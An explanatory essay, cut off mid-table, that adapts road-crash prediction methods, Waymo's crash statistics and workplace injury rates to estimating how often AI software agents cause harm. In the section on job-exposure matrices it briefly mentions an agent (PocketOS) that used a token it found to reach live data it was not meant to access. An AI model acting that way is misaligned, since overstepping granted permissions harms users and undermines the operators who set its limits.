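A national rate is a poor guide to a particular road, so American engineers use *safety performance functions*, regression equations that predict the yearly crashes at a type of site from its traffic and, for a stretch of road between junctions, its length. When FHWA researchers modelled crashes on rural roads in Minnesota and Washington State, exposure and traffic counts were the main variables. Others that mattered included lane width, shoulder width and curves.

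The standard collection of these equations is the Highway Safety Manual, which the association of American state highway officials published in 2010. For a rural road with one lane in each direction, the Highway Safety Manual's *Predictive Method for Rural Two-Lane Two-Way Roads* gives

crashes per year = vehicles per day × miles × 365 × 10⁻⁶ × e^(−0.312)

The terms before the last one multiply to give the exposure, in millions of vehicle miles per year. The last term, about 0.732, is the crash rate per million vehicle miles. If 10,000 vehicles a day use one mile of such a road, the exposure is 3.65 million vehicle miles a year and the predicted number of crashes is 3.65 × 0.732 = 2.67 a year.

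This total covers crashes of every severity except those that a junction causes. By the manual's default proportions, 32.1% of them injure or kill somebody and 1.3% are fatal. The road should have an injury or fatal crash about every 14 months, but a fatal one only about every 29 years. No engineer could estimate the fatal rate from this road's own history. The equation avoids this problem because it is based on data from many similar roads.

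The figure of 2.67 applies to a road that meets a list of base conditions, including 12-foot lanes, 6-foot paved shoulders, no curves, no slope, no lighting and five driveways per mile. Traffic must also be no more than about 17,800 vehicles a day, because the manual doesn't vouch for the equation far beyond that. For any other road, the engineer multiplies by one factor for each departure from the base conditions and then by a calibration factor for the state or district:

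predicted crashes = base prediction × factor 1 × factor 2 × … × calibration factor

For example, if narrow lanes raise crashes by 20%, another feature lowers them by 10%, and the calibration factor is 1.1, the prediction becomes 2.67 × 1.2 × 0.9 × 1.1, or about 3.2 crashes a year.

This method has two weaknesses that matter for agents. The first is that its calibration factor doesn't separate differences in danger from differences in reporting. According to the Highway Safety Manual's *Part C Introduction and Applications Guidance* (2009), crash levels differ between places partly because of weather and partly because their thresholds for reporting a crash differ. A calibration factor of 1.1 might therefore mean that the roads are more dangerous or only that more crashes are reported. This doesn't matter for predicting next year's reported crashes in the same district, but it means the factor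 can't be used to rank districts by safety.

Multiplying the factors also assumes that each works independently, and the manual states that little research supports this. Wider lanes and wider shoulders prevent some of the same crashes, so multiplying their factors can overstate their combined effect. The manual leaves engineers to correct for this using their own judgment.

An equivalent for agents would start from the expected rate of harm in a base deployment, perhaps one model version working in a test copy of a system while a person approves each command. It would then multiply that rate by factors for longer tasks, broader permissions and weaker supervision. This structure transfers easily because it is another form of the regression with an offset. The assumption that the factors act independently would probably fail more often for agents than for roads, because a reviewer and a narrow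 permission can both stop the same deletion.

Equivalent numbers for AI agents would also go out of date much faster. The manual's default severity shares for rural roads come from crashes in Washington State between 2002 and 2006. California's transport department was still preparing for the second edition in May 2026 (Caltrans, *Highway Safety Manual 2nd Edition (HSM2) Implementation*, 2026). Engineers can tolerate old data and slow updates because rural roads change far more slowly than the models inside agents.

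### Overdispersion and the negative binomial model

The equation would predict 2.67 crashes a year on each of 1,000 one-mile roads that meet the base conditions and carry 10,000 vehicles a day. If that were each road's true long-run average, the yearly counts would follow a Poisson distribution, and their variance would equal their mean.

Real counts vary more than that, which is called *overdispersion*. The equation leaves out much that affects crashes. The manual mentions drivers' age, experience, alcohol use and seat belt use, the weather, and how traffic varies over the day. Two roads that have the same inputs to the equation can therefore have quite different long-run averages.

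The negative binomial model allows for this with one extra number, the overdispersion parameter k:

variance = mean + k × mean²

For rural two-lane roads, the manual sets k at 0.236 divided by the length in miles. On the one-mile road, the variance is 2.67 + 0.236 × 2.67², or about 4.4, which is 1.6 times the variance under a Poisson model. The larger variance raises the chance of a year without any crashes from 7% to 13%, and the chance of a year with five or more from 13% to 17%.

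In the usual derivation of the model, the square root of k is the standard deviation of the roads' true average crash rates, as a share of their mean. For one-mile roads it is about 0.49, so a typical road's long-run crash rate can easily be 50% higher or lower than predicted, even after the equation has accounted for traffic, length and design.

The same model should also work for agents, where it would describe how much companies differ after an analyst has adjusted for volume, autonomy and permissions. The value of k will probably be larger than for roads, because an engineer can measure most of a rural road's important features from the roadside, but an outsider can't see how good a company's backups are or how many passwords have been left on its machines.

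### Regression to the mean and the empirical Bayes correction

Suppose the road with a prediction of 2.67 crashes has five in one year. The road may be more dangerous than the equation predicts, or the extra crashes may be due to chance.

Chance alone can give a road a bad year. If, for illustration, each of the 1,000 identical roads has a long-run average of 2.67 crashes a year, about 133 of them will have five or more in any one year, with an average of 5.6. The next year, those same roads will fall back to an average of 2.67. If the authorities had put up warning signs on them in between, the signs would appear to have prevented more than half of the crashes. Statisticians call this fall *regression to the mean*. It affects any group selected because of its bad record.

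The *empirical Bayes* method corrects for it by taking a weighted average of the prediction and the record. In the manual's version,

estimate = w × predicted + (1 − w) × observed

w = 1 / (1 + k × predicted)

For the example road, k × predicted is 0.236 × 2.67 = 0.63, so w is 1 / 1.63 = 0.613. The estimate is then 0.613 × 2.67 + 0.387 × 5, or about 3.6 crashes a year. If the model is right, roads of this kind that had five crashes this year will average about 3.6 next year. A road of the same kind with no crashes this year gets an estimate of 1.6.

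A large k means that similar roads differ a lot, so the method gives less weight to the prediction and more to the road's own record. A longer record also gets more weight. If the road has five crashes in each of two years, the totals are ten observed crashes and 5.34 predicted, w falls to 0.44, and the estimate rises to 4.0 crashes a year. The manual recommends using at least two years of crash data.

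Hauer, Harwood and colleagues say in *Estimating Safety by the Empirical Bayes Method* that removing regression-to-the-mean bias is important whenever a site's accident history is connected to the reason for assessing it. Agents meet this condition, because people mostly start asking how safe a coding agent is after it has deleted something.

In a hypothetical example of this correction applied to agents, companies of a certain kind average 25 harms per million tasks, and k is 1. One such company's agents complete 40,000 tasks, so the prediction is one harm and w is one half. If the company records three harms, its estimated rate is 50 per million tasks, rather than the 75 calculated from its record alone. If it records none, the estimate is 12.5 per million rather than zero.

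This is probably the most useful road method for agents, because most companies will have too few harms to estimate a rate from their own records alone. But it needs a reference group of comparable deployments whose harms and exposure somebody has counted. Without that group, a company has no prediction to average with its own count and cannot estimate k.

### Whether crashes grow in proportion to traffic

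In the manual's equation for a stretch of rural road, doubling the traffic doubles the predicted crashes. The equations for junctions raise the traffic on the main road to one power and the traffic on the side road to another. Each exponent is below one, so doubling the traffic on only one of the roads less than doubles the predicted crashes. The last two columns of the table below are calculated from these exponents.

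| Site on a rural two-lane road | Exponent, main road | Exponent, side road | Crashes if main-road traffic doubles | Crashes if traffic on both roads doubles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stretch between junctions | 1 | – | × 2.0 | – |
| Three-leg junction, stop sign | 0.79 | 0.49 | × 1.7 | × 2.4 |
| Four-leg junction, stop signs | 0.60 | 0.61 | × 1.5 | × 2.3 |
| Four-leg junction, traffic lights | 0.60 | 0.20 | × 1.5 | × 1.7 |

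When only the main road gets busier, crashes rise less than proportionally. But at junctions with stop signs, the exponents for traffic on the two roads add up to more than one, so if all traffic doubles, crashes more than double and each driver's risk rises. This may be because many junction crashes involve two vehicles on crossing paths, and vehicles cross paths more often as traffic grows on either road. At junctions with traffic lights, the exponents add up to 0.80, so each driver's risk falls when all traffic doubles.

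Injuries to pedestrians and cyclists rise less than proportionally with their numbers, a pattern researchers call *safety in numbers*. Elvik and Goel (2019), in *Safety-in-numbers*, pooled the published estimates and found exponents close to 0.40 for all groups of road users, though individual studies differed widely. With an exponent of 0.40, if the number of cyclists doubled, their injuries would rise by 32% and each cyclist's risk would fall by about a third.

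Cities with twice as many cyclists tend to have far fewer than twice as many cyclist injuries. It is less certain that a city that doubles its cycling will see the same pattern, because nearly all the evidence compares different places at one time. Cities with a lot of cycling may have built better cycle lanes, or people there may have taken up cycling because the roads became safer.

Aldred and colleagues tested whether injuries rose less than in proportion where cycling had grown over time in 202 areas of Britain. They compared census counts of people who cycled to work in 1991, 2001 and 2011 with police records of deaths and serious injuries. Between 1991 and 2001 the exponent was 0.33 (95% interval 0.10 to 0.56), which fits safety in numbers. Between 2001 and 2011 it was 0.79 (0.50 to 1.08), and that interval includes 1, which would mean injuries rose in proportion to cycling.

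Nationally, deaths and serious injuries among cyclists rose more in the second decade than either exponent would predict. The number of people cycling to work rose by 14%. With an exponent of 0.79 and nothing else changing, deaths and serious injuries would have risen by 11%, but they rose by 18%. Risk per cycling commuter rose by 4%, while it fell by 41% for pedestrians and 49% for motor vehicle users. So even a real exponent below one doesn't guarantee that an activity will become safer as it grows, because other factors that affect the rate also change.

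Random errors in an exposure measure push its estimated exponent towards zero, so a noisy count of cyclists can make cycling appear to have some safety in numbers when it has none. The British census asks only about the usual way of travelling to work, which directly covers about a third of adult cycling, and in 1991 it put the question to a 10% sample. Regression to the mean could add to the apparent effect, because the areas where cycling grew in the 1990s started with double the injury rate of the others, and some of that excess may have been chance.

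Researchers who think the effect is causal have two main explanations, which *Cycling injury risk in London* calls physical and behavioural. The physical explanation is that more cyclists share the same passing cars, so each is less exposed to them. The behavioural explanation is that drivers who regularly see cyclists look out for them. The London study found lower risk on roads with more cyclists even after adjusting for the road features in its model, such as speed limits, so better infrastructure is less likely to explain the whole effect.

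Aslak Fyhri, who led a three-year study in Oslo, argues that having more cyclists on the road makes cycling safer. His team surveyed road users and analysed hours of traffic video, and BikeRadar's *Here's why you're less likely to be hit by a car* reports that the results confirm the effect. The main comparison is with summer, when the streets have more bicycles. The street layout stays roughly the same between seasons, although summer also brings better light and drier roads.

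Elvik found that the safety-in-numbers effect is stronger where there are few pedestrians or cyclists than where there are many, and describes this as the opposite of what one would expect. The finding is hard to reconcile with the behavioural explanation. *A Transport Policy Whose Injury Impacts May Go Unnoticed* concludes that researchers know too little about the mechanisms to call the relationship causal. That seems right. The pattern is consistent enough that forecasters shouldn't assume crashes grow in proportion to traffic everywhere, but nobody should count on it to make expansion safe.

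The exponent on volume could also be above or below one for agents, and analysts should estimate it by following the same deployments over time. Comparing large users with small ones would have the same problem as with cycling, because the companies that run the most agents may also have the best engineers. Measuring use with a poor proxy would make growth look safer than it is.

### Behavioural adaptation

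A safety measure can also change how people behave. If drivers respond to better brakes by going faster, they lose some of the safety benefit. Researchers call this *behavioural adaptation*, and the evidence for it is mixed.

*Are car safety systems associated with more speeding violations?*, a study of Israeli police records, reviews earlier work on the question, much of it about helmets. One study found that wearing a helmet made no difference to cyclists' speed, while another found that men rode significantly faster with a helmet and women did not. In a third, cyclists who said they always wore a helmet got into risky situations more often than those who said they did not. Motorcyclists who wore helmets tended to compensate by speeding, even after the researchers controlled for awareness of risk.

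A meta-analysis in the same review found that helmets had reduced cyclists' injuries, with limited evidence of any negative effect, so faster riding doesn't show that helmets fail. Comparing people who always wear helmets with people who don't also gives only weak evidence of adaptation, because the two groups may have differed before any of them wore a helmet. At most, the evidence shows that some people sometimes offset part of the protection.

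Crash predictions depend heavily on how the benefit of a safety change was measured. A test-track estimate may be too high because it leaves out how drivers respond to the change, which an estimate from crashes before and after the change already includes.

Drivers' adaptation to safety measures has a close parallel in how people use AI agents. A user may stop reading approval requests after a month without trouble, or give an agent access to the live database because the new version has an undo button. Users may adapt faster than drivers, since widening an agent's permissions can take a single click. Counting the commands that a safeguard blocks in a laboratory would miss this adaptation. To detect it, an operator would need to compare harms per task before and after introducing the safeguard, preferably against similar deployments without it, and record whether users changed the tasks and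 permissions they gave the agent.

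## Crash rates of automated vehicles

Automated vehicles are the only widely used AI system whose harm rate is based on a good record of exposure. The robotaxi company Waymo publishes its mileage as well as its crashes. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta.

### Waymo's figures

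Waymo compares its cars with average human drivers covering the same distance in the same areas. It counts crashes regardless of who was at fault.

| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected with human drivers | Waymo, per million miles | Humans, per million miles | Reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% (85–99%) |
| Airbag opens in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% (77–85%) |
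| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% (79–85%) |

The counts are calculated from the rates and reductions that Waymo publishes. The intervals are calculated from those counts using the exact Poisson method, with the human rate treated as known.

The largest reduction, in serious crashes, is also the least certain because it is based on only three crashes in 271.3 million miles. That count is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 0.002 to 0.032 per million miles, a 14-fold range. The human rate is far above this range, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, but three crashes are too few to distinguish a 95% reduction from a 90% one.

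Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues published earlier versions of this comparison in the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*. According to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), their 2024 paper covered 7.1 million miles and found 80% fewer injury crashes and 55% fewer police-reported crashes. Their 2025 paper covered 56.7 million miles, divided crashes into eleven types and found the largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at intersections. Mileage has grown 38-fold since the 2024 paper and the reduction in injury crashes has barely changed, although Waymo has added cities and refined its method.

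The figures also allow a rough check on forecasting harm from volume. Outside Atlanta, Waymo's cars had about 0.67 injury crashes per million miles. Multiplying this rate by the 8.6 million miles they drove in Atlanta gives 5.8 crashes, while the published Atlanta rate implies seven. Lowering Atlanta's human rate by the reduction seen elsewhere gives ten. Both estimates are consistent with seven, given how much such small counts vary. The first method may be better, because Waymo's injury rate in San Francisco is only 1.2 times its rate in Phoenix, while the human rate in San Francisco is 3.4 times the human rate in Phoenix. This check was made in hindsight, and the case was fairly easy because the same company was running similar cars in another warm city.

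### Building the human benchmark

The human rates come from police crash records and estimated mileage for passenger vehicles in the same counties, excluding freeways. They count crashed vehicles rather than crashes. An average police-reported crash involves 1.8 vehicles, but usually only one of them would belong to a small robotaxi fleet. In 2022, the United States had 1.9 police-reported crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Comparing Waymo's crashed-vehicle rate with the human crash rate would make Waymo look almost 80% worse than it should.

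The benchmark also has to reflect where in a city the cars drive, since denser areas generally have more crashes per mile. Suppose people have two crashes per million miles in the suburbs and six downtown, and do 80% of their driving in the suburbs. Their average is 2.8. But if a robotaxi company does 70% of its driving downtown, the fair benchmark is 4.8. Waymo reweights the human rates this way, using the miles its cars drive in each small area of the map.

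### Disputes over the benchmark

Underreporting of human crashes can't explain most of the difference between Waymo's crash rates and those of human drivers. Waymo must report any crash in which someone alleges an injury, while many human drivers never call the police. Waymo therefore raises the human injury-crash rate, using a federal estimate that 32% of injury crashes go unreported. Without that correction, the human rate would be about 2.56 per million miles, and Waymo's rate would be 74% lower instead of 82% lower. Waymo doesn't correct the human rates for airbag or serious-injury crashes, and the reductions for those crashes are about as large or larger.

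The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers, addressed the same problem by removing crashes from the automated vehicles' record if a reasonable person would not have reported them to the police. It examined 736 crashes on public roads from 2021 to 2024, involving several companies, and kept 22% of them (*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026). Of the crashes it kept, 64 involved Waymo cars without a driver, over about 50 million miles.

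That gives 1.28 crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers, or 68% fewer. For injury crashes, Auto Service World reports rates of 0.28 and 1.49, or 81% fewer. Both injury rates are less than half of those that Waymo uses, yet the reductions are almost identical. The counting rule affects the ratio much less than it affects either rate, because a change in the rule moves both rates. Similarly, a comparison of two AI agents under one reporting rule could be sound even if nobody trusts the absolute rate of either.

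The two studies' results differ more for individual cities. IIHS found 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix and 71% fewer in Los Angeles, but only 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. In Waymo's figures, San Francisco has the largest reduction in injury crashes of the four cities, at 90%. IIHS's city figures include crashes without injuries and stop at 2024, which probably explains some of the difference, but perhaps not all of it.

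Another objection is that Waymo picks easy routes. Quartz (2026) notes that analysts point to its reliance on urban roads it has mapped in advance. The location adjustment partly addresses this by comparing Waymo with people driving in the same parts of town. Crash rates are higher late at night, but the comparison doesn't adjust for time of day because the human mileage data are annual averages. It also includes no freeways and no appreciable snow, so it provides evidence about the streets Waymo uses but very little about driving in general.

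The average human driver is also an easy benchmark to beat, since the average includes people who are drunk or texting, and people in old cars. Nobody has mileage data for sober, attentive drivers alone, but a study of insurance claims did look at newer cars separately. Over 25 million miles, Waymo's cars had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human-driven cars of all ages and 90% fewer than those from model years 2018 to 2021, so the age of the cars explains little of the difference.

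Robotaxis sometimes drive empty, which leaves fewer people to injure. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and crashes in which an airbag deployed fell by about as much as injury crashes. This reply is convincing for injuries overall, though empty seats could still account for a small part of the drop.

A stronger objection is that Waymo produced most of this research and worked with the reinsurer Swiss Re on the insurance studies. The main papers did pass peer review, and anyone can download the data and repeat the calculations. IIHS independently reached a similar overall result, but it had to use mileage that Waymo supplies voluntarily. The mileage is much harder for outsiders to check than the crashes, which they can compare with police reports.

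### The rule of three and the miles needed

Waymo says it has too few miles to detect a difference in deaths, so it does not publish a separate comparison for them. The *rule of three* shows roughly how many miles it would need. If n trials each have a small probability p of an event, the number of events approximately follows a Poisson distribution with mean n × p. When that mean is 3, the chance of seeing no events is about 5%, so n trials without an event rule out, with 95% confidence, only values of p above about 3/n.

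In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock used this reasoning to calculate how far automated vehicles would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. If each mile counts as a trial, a fleet would need to drive 3 / 0.0000000109, or about 275 million, miles without a death to show that its death rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. At the time, Google's fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles.

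The required mileage grows once the fleet has some failures, as any real fleet will. Kalra and Paddock calculated that estimating a fleet's death rate to within 20% would require about 96 deaths, because the relative error of a Poisson count is inversely proportional to the square root of the count: (1.96 / 0.2)² ≈ 96. At the human death rate, a fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles to reach that count. They also calculated the miles needed for an 80% chance of detecting a true 20% improvement over human drivers.

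| Miles needed to | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show a rate no worse than the human one, with no failures | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Estimate the rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Detect a 20% improvement | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

Waymo's 271.3 million miles exceed every mileage requirement for injuries and crashes. They fall just short of the smallest requirement for deaths, which applies only if there have been no deaths. With one death, the 3 in the rule becomes 4.7 and the requirement rises to about 435 million miles. With two, it becomes 6.3 and the requirement is about 580 million.

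At the 2013 rate, we would expect human drivers to have about three deaths in 271.3 million miles. That national rate is only a rough benchmark for city streets, because it also covers freeways, rural roads and motorcycles. CleanTechnica's *why autonomous vehicles need billions of miles* (2025) argued that when Waymo had driven 96 million miles, a record with no deaths would have been almost no evidence of safer driving, because average human drivers would have about one death over that distance and a 35% chance of none.

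A large improvement takes far fewer miles to detect than a small one. If Waymo's cars cut the death rate by 80%, an exact Poisson test would need about 580 million miles to have at least an 80% chance of showing that their rate is below 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Waymo's total was a little over 220 million miles in March 2026, and it was adding about 50 million a quarter. At that pace it would reach 580 million around the end of 2027.

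Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies could not prove their cars safe with respect to deaths by test-driving them before release, and that conclusion has held up. The evidence on injuries became strong because Waymo put its cars into public service, so the public was exposed to the risk while the evidence accumulated.

*Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post on a mailing list for safety engineers, criticises the calculation for ignoring everything about a car except its miles without an accident. It proposes asking instead how much the driving adds to the confidence that developers already had from their precautions. Simulation is one source of such confidence. In Waymo's reconstructions of fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, its software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who started them, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is useful evidence, but simulating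 crashes that humans caused can't reveal new kinds of crash that the software might cause.

The calculation also assumes that the system doesn't change while the miles accumulate. Waymo's main results pool many software versions, because splitting them by version would leave too few crashes in each group. If a new version had serious-injury crashes at twice the previous rate, a pooled rate based on three such crashes would take a long time to show it.

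### Driver assistance and the missing mileage

One fleet's crash rate does not show how danger changes with autonomy. Car autonomy is usually rated on a scale from SAE International, an engineering standards body. The scale runs from Level 0, which has no automation, to Level 5, which would drive anywhere without a person and does not yet exist. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed while the driver watches constantly. At Level 3, the driver can stop watching under specified conditions but must take over on request. Waymo's cars are Level 4 and need no supervision within set conditions, although they can request information from remote staff.

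Since 2021, NHTSA's Standing General Order has required manufacturers and operators to report crashes of vehicles with Level 2 or higher automation. The order covers a crash if the automation was on at any time in the 30 seconds before it. This window includes crashes that happen just after the car hands control back, but it also includes some in which a person was driving at impact.

NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) estimates that companies will report 5,425 crashes a year involving automated driving systems (Levels 3 to 5) and 3,704 involving Level 2 systems. The total for automated systems is higher because they have a lower reporting threshold, which includes many crashes with only property damage. For the more severe crashes, which companies must report within five days, the estimates are 2,810 for automated systems and 3,704 for Level 2. These categories still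 differ slightly, because a crash that only leads to a tow counts for automated systems but not for Level 2.

Level 2 systems are in millions of privately owned cars, and manufacturers do not have to report how far those cars travel with the system on, so the crash counts cannot be converted into a rate per mile. The counts are also incomplete. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that a manufacturer may never learn of a crash unless the owner contacts it. A company whose cars transmit detailed data can report more crashes than a competitor just because it learns of more of them.

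In April 2026, IIHS (2026) asked NHTSA to require monthly mileage by location. NHTSA declined in May, saying that mileage would change the programme's focus and add to its burden. The agency uses the crash reports to find defects, and can request mileage when it investigates one. Auto Innovators, the manufacturers' trade association, complains that the data lack context because nobody has adjusted them for the number of vehicles or miles driven. This is correct, but NHTSA noted when it first released the data that manufacturers hold those numbers.

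The evidence on partial supervision is thin. IIHS says that watching an automated system is monotonous and tires people's attention, and that many drivers trust the system too much. If so, this is another case of behavioural adaptation, but IIHS gives no crash rate to show how large the effect is.

Data from test cars with trained safety drivers are better, because California requires companies to report test mileage. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) found that supervised test cars in San Francisco crashed about as often per mile as human drivers. But trained safety drivers are a poor guide to ordinary owners. The study also found a higher crash rate for Cruise's driverless cars than for Waymo's. Both were Level 4, so cars at the same level of automation can have different crash rates, although Cruise's figure came from only about 750,000 miles.

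Comparing earlier test data with IIHS's driverless rate doesn't isolate the effect of removing the supervisor. *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* (2021) lists 63 crashes in 4.1 million miles of Waymo tests from 2015 to 2019, or 15 per million miles. That is 12 times IIHS's rate, but different reporting thresholds could explain much of the difference, because California made companies report crashes with any amount of damage and IIHS discarded most minor crashes. The cars also improved over those years.

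Kalra and Paddock note that developers can examine each intervention in a supervised test and work out whether the car would have crashed without it. Unlike crash counts, this separates the system's error rate from the supervisor's success in catching errors. Companies could do the same with the actions that people stop an AI agent from taking, provided they record them.

### What software agents lack

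Waymo's crash rate can be measured because Waymo owns the cars, records every mile and learns of nearly every crash. The law requires it to report those crashes, and human drivers' crash rates provide a baseline. These conditions hold only partly for software agents.

| Condition | Waymo's cars | Level 2 cars | Software agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logged exposure | Miles, published by area | Some makers can log miles, but need not report them | Tool calls and sessions, mostly in private logs |
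| Visible harm | Damage, injuries, open airbags | The same, but the maker may not hear of it | Outages are visible; a wrong figure or leaked file may not be |
| Mandatory reports | Yes | Yes, for severe crashes the maker knows about | No general duty to report ordinary losses |
| Human baseline | Police records and traffic estimates | The same, if drivers' use could be matched by road | Very few counts of people's errors on comparable tasks |

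In this respect, an agent that works overnight without supervision is closer to a Level 2 car than to a robotaxi. One company builds the model, another may build the tool around it, and a customer runs it on its own systems. The developer may hold the log of what the agent did, while only the customer knows that a deletion destroyed a week's work. Someone has to combine the log with the customer's account of the harm before anyone can calculate a rate.

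The human baseline matters less for forecasting than for deciding whether to replace a person with an agent. A company making that decision needs to know how often people wipe databases by mistake. The Atlanta estimate of 5.8 crashes used only Waymo's crash rate elsewhere and its mileage in Atlanta, with no human data.

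## Workplace injury rates per hour worked

Workplace injuries resemble agent harms more than robotaxi crashes do. They vary widely in kind and severity, they happen at very many separate organisations, and an employer that records one makes its figures look worse. American statisticians have published national injury rates under these conditions since the 1970s.

### The recordable case rate

American employers mostly measure safety by the *recordable case rate*:

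rate = recordable cases × 200,000 / hours worked

A case is recordable if a work-related injury or illness makes someone lose consciousness, need medical treatment beyond first aid, miss work, or move to restricted or different duties. For example, a cut that needs stitches is recordable, but one that needs only a plaster usually isn't.

The 200,000 is the number of hours that 100 people work in a year, at 40 hours a week for 50 weeks, so the rate is the number of cases per 100 full-time workers per year. For example, a company with seven cases and 980,000 hours worked, the equivalent of 490 full-time workers, has a rate of 7 × 200,000 / 980,000, or 1.43. Dividing by hours rather than people keeps a company with many part-timers from looking safer than it is. The rate for deaths uses 200 million hours, or 100,000 full-time workers, because deaths are much rarer.

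Private employers reported 2.41 million injuries and illnesses in 2025, or 2.3 per 100 full-time workers, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employer-Reported Workplace Injuries and Illnesses* (2026). The total fell by 3% from 2024, but respiratory illnesses, which had risen sharply during the pandemic, accounted for about half of the drop. Injuries alone fell by 1.5%. By industry, the rate ranged from 0.3 in finance and insurance to 4.4 in transportation and warehousing.

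The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *National Census of Fatal Occupational Injuries in 2024* (2026) reports 5,070 deaths in 2024, the latest year available, or 3.3 per 100,000 full-time workers. Construction Dive reported rates of 20.9 in agriculture, forestry and fishing, 13.8 in mining, 12.2 in transportation and warehousing, and 9.2 in construction. At the low end, the National Safety Council's *Work Safety Introduction* gives a rate of 0.5 for education and health care, excluding homicides and suicides.

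Official injury rates for the same industry can differ. For mining in 2025, the US Department of Labor announced 1.74 injuries per 200,000 hours, while the Bureau of Labor Statistics gives a rate of 1.1. The Bureau's rate also covers oil and gas extraction, which has fewer injuries per hour, so most of the gap probably comes from how each agency defines mining.

### A survey of injuries and a census of deaths

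The Bureau of Labor Statistics counts injuries by surveying employers. The national sample has about 230,000 workplaces, according to the State of Oregon. According to the Bureau's *Survey of Occupational Injuries and Illnesses*, statisticians sort workplaces into cells by state, industry, ownership and size, and draw a larger sample where injury rates vary more. If they draw 5 of the 100 workplaces in a cell, each case at those five counts 20 times. The workplaces report from injury logs that the law requires them to keep.

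Sampling employers' injury logs gives a lot of detail at a reasonable cost, and statisticians can calculate the sampling error. But it misses cases that employers never logged, and a larger sample wouldn't fix that.

The survey once covered deaths as well, but it measured them poorly. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Census of Fatal Occupational Injuries*, different organisations' estimates ranged from 3,000 to 11,000 deaths a year. After a National Academy of Sciences review in 1987, the Bureau set up a census, which has covered every state since 1992. State officials look for deaths in death certificates, police and coroners' reports, compensation claims, news stories and other records, then match the documents by name to avoid counting anyone twice. For 2024 they reviewed more than 25,500 documents, about five per death. If an employer doesn't report a death, another record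 very likely will. The death rate still has some sampling error, because its denominator relies on a household survey.

Many organisations hand over these records only because the Bureau of Labor Statistics, which is separate from the agency that inspects workplaces, promises to use them for statistics alone. A census of severe agent harms would probably need the same promise and the same separation, since a company that has just lost its customers' data has little reason to send the logs to a regulator. The census would also have fewer records to draw on, because a deleted database has no equivalent of a coroner's report, although an insurance claim, a customer's complaint and a public outage notice might all describe the same event.

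### Tracing risk to jobs and tasks

An industry's rate averages over jobs with very different risks. Within construction, roofers had 48.7 deaths per 100,000 full-time workers in 2024, carpenters 7.5, electricians 5.3 and construction managers 1.2, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Rate and number of fatal work injuries in selected occupations*. Across all the occupations listed, the rate ranged from 0.4 for registered nurses to 110.4 for loggers. Far more truck and delivery drivers died than loggers (950 compared with 51), even though loggers had the higher rate.

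A rate by occupation doesn't show which hazard in the job causes the harm. Epidemiologists who study slow-developing diseases use a *job-exposure matrix*, a table with a row for each job and a column for each hazard, such as silica dust or noise. Each cell holds an estimate of how much of that hazard the job involves, based on measurements or expert judgement. A researcher who knows only someone's job history can look up each job and add up the exposure. Suppose the matrix lists 2 units of a fume per year for welders and 0.5 for welding supervisors. Someone who spent five years as a welder and ten as a supervisor has an estimated exposure of 5 × 2 + 10 × 0.5, or 15 units.

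A matrix for agents could have kinds of task as rows and kinds of damage as columns. Each cell would hold the share of a task's tool calls that could do that damage, which is the component *a* in the model of harm per task. Suppose agents perform 10,000 code reviews of 20 calls each and 1,000 software releases of 50 calls each. If none of the review calls and 40% of the release calls could delete live data, only 20,000 of the 250,000 calls could do so. A forecaster who used all 250,000 as exposure would wrongly expect more deletions whenever people asked for more code reviews.

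A matrix assigns everyone in a job the same exposure, so it misses the higher exposure of people in a workshop with a broken extractor fan. This could be a worse problem for agents. A matrix would probably have listed the PocketOS agent as having no access to live data, because nobody had meant it to have the token it found.

Injury risk is also higher for people who are new to a job. *Association between Occupational Injury and Subsequent Employment Termination* reviews decades of studies in which new employees got hurt more often, including early Bureau data in which injury rates were highest in the first three months. Some of the other evidence is weaker because it doesn't account for hours worked. In American mining, for example, people in their first year of employment had 28% of more than 86,000 injuries from 1995 to 2004, but that shows a higher rate only if they worked less than 28%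 of the hours. *Active learning and sector-specific simulations mitigate the first-month injury risk* cites a Bhutanese finding that workers with less than a month's employment had 67% of accidents, which also doesn't account for their share of hours worked.

Newcomers may also get the more dangerous work. Another complication is that many people who change employers keep doing the same job and bring their experience with them, as Bena, Giraudo and colleagues (2013) point out in *Job tenure and work injuries*. *The Impact of Job, Site, and Industry Experience* notes that even the largest meta-analyses have mixed findings on experience. The extra risk in the first few months looks real, but it is less clear how much experience beyond that helps.

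A worker's job and tenure are the nearest counterparts to an agent's task and permissions, because a job largely determines what a person works on and employers tend to trust long-serving staff with more. The comparison does not hold for learning, since people get to know a site while an agent may begin each session with no memory of the last. A model update also makes every deployment new again, so an analyst should record the age of the current model version as well as the age of the deployment.

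### Injuries missing from the records

Rosenman, Kalush and colleagues, in *How Much Work-Related Injury and Illness is Missed*, measured the gaps in the Bureau's survey by matching individual people in Michigan's survey records and workers' compensation claims for 1999 to 2001. They compared cases with more than seven days off work. The table shows yearly averages, weighted to represent the whole state.

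| | In compensation records | Not in compensation records |
|---|---|---|
| In the Bureau's survey | 13,685 | 17,115 |
| Not in the survey | 48,579 | 15,654 (estimated) |

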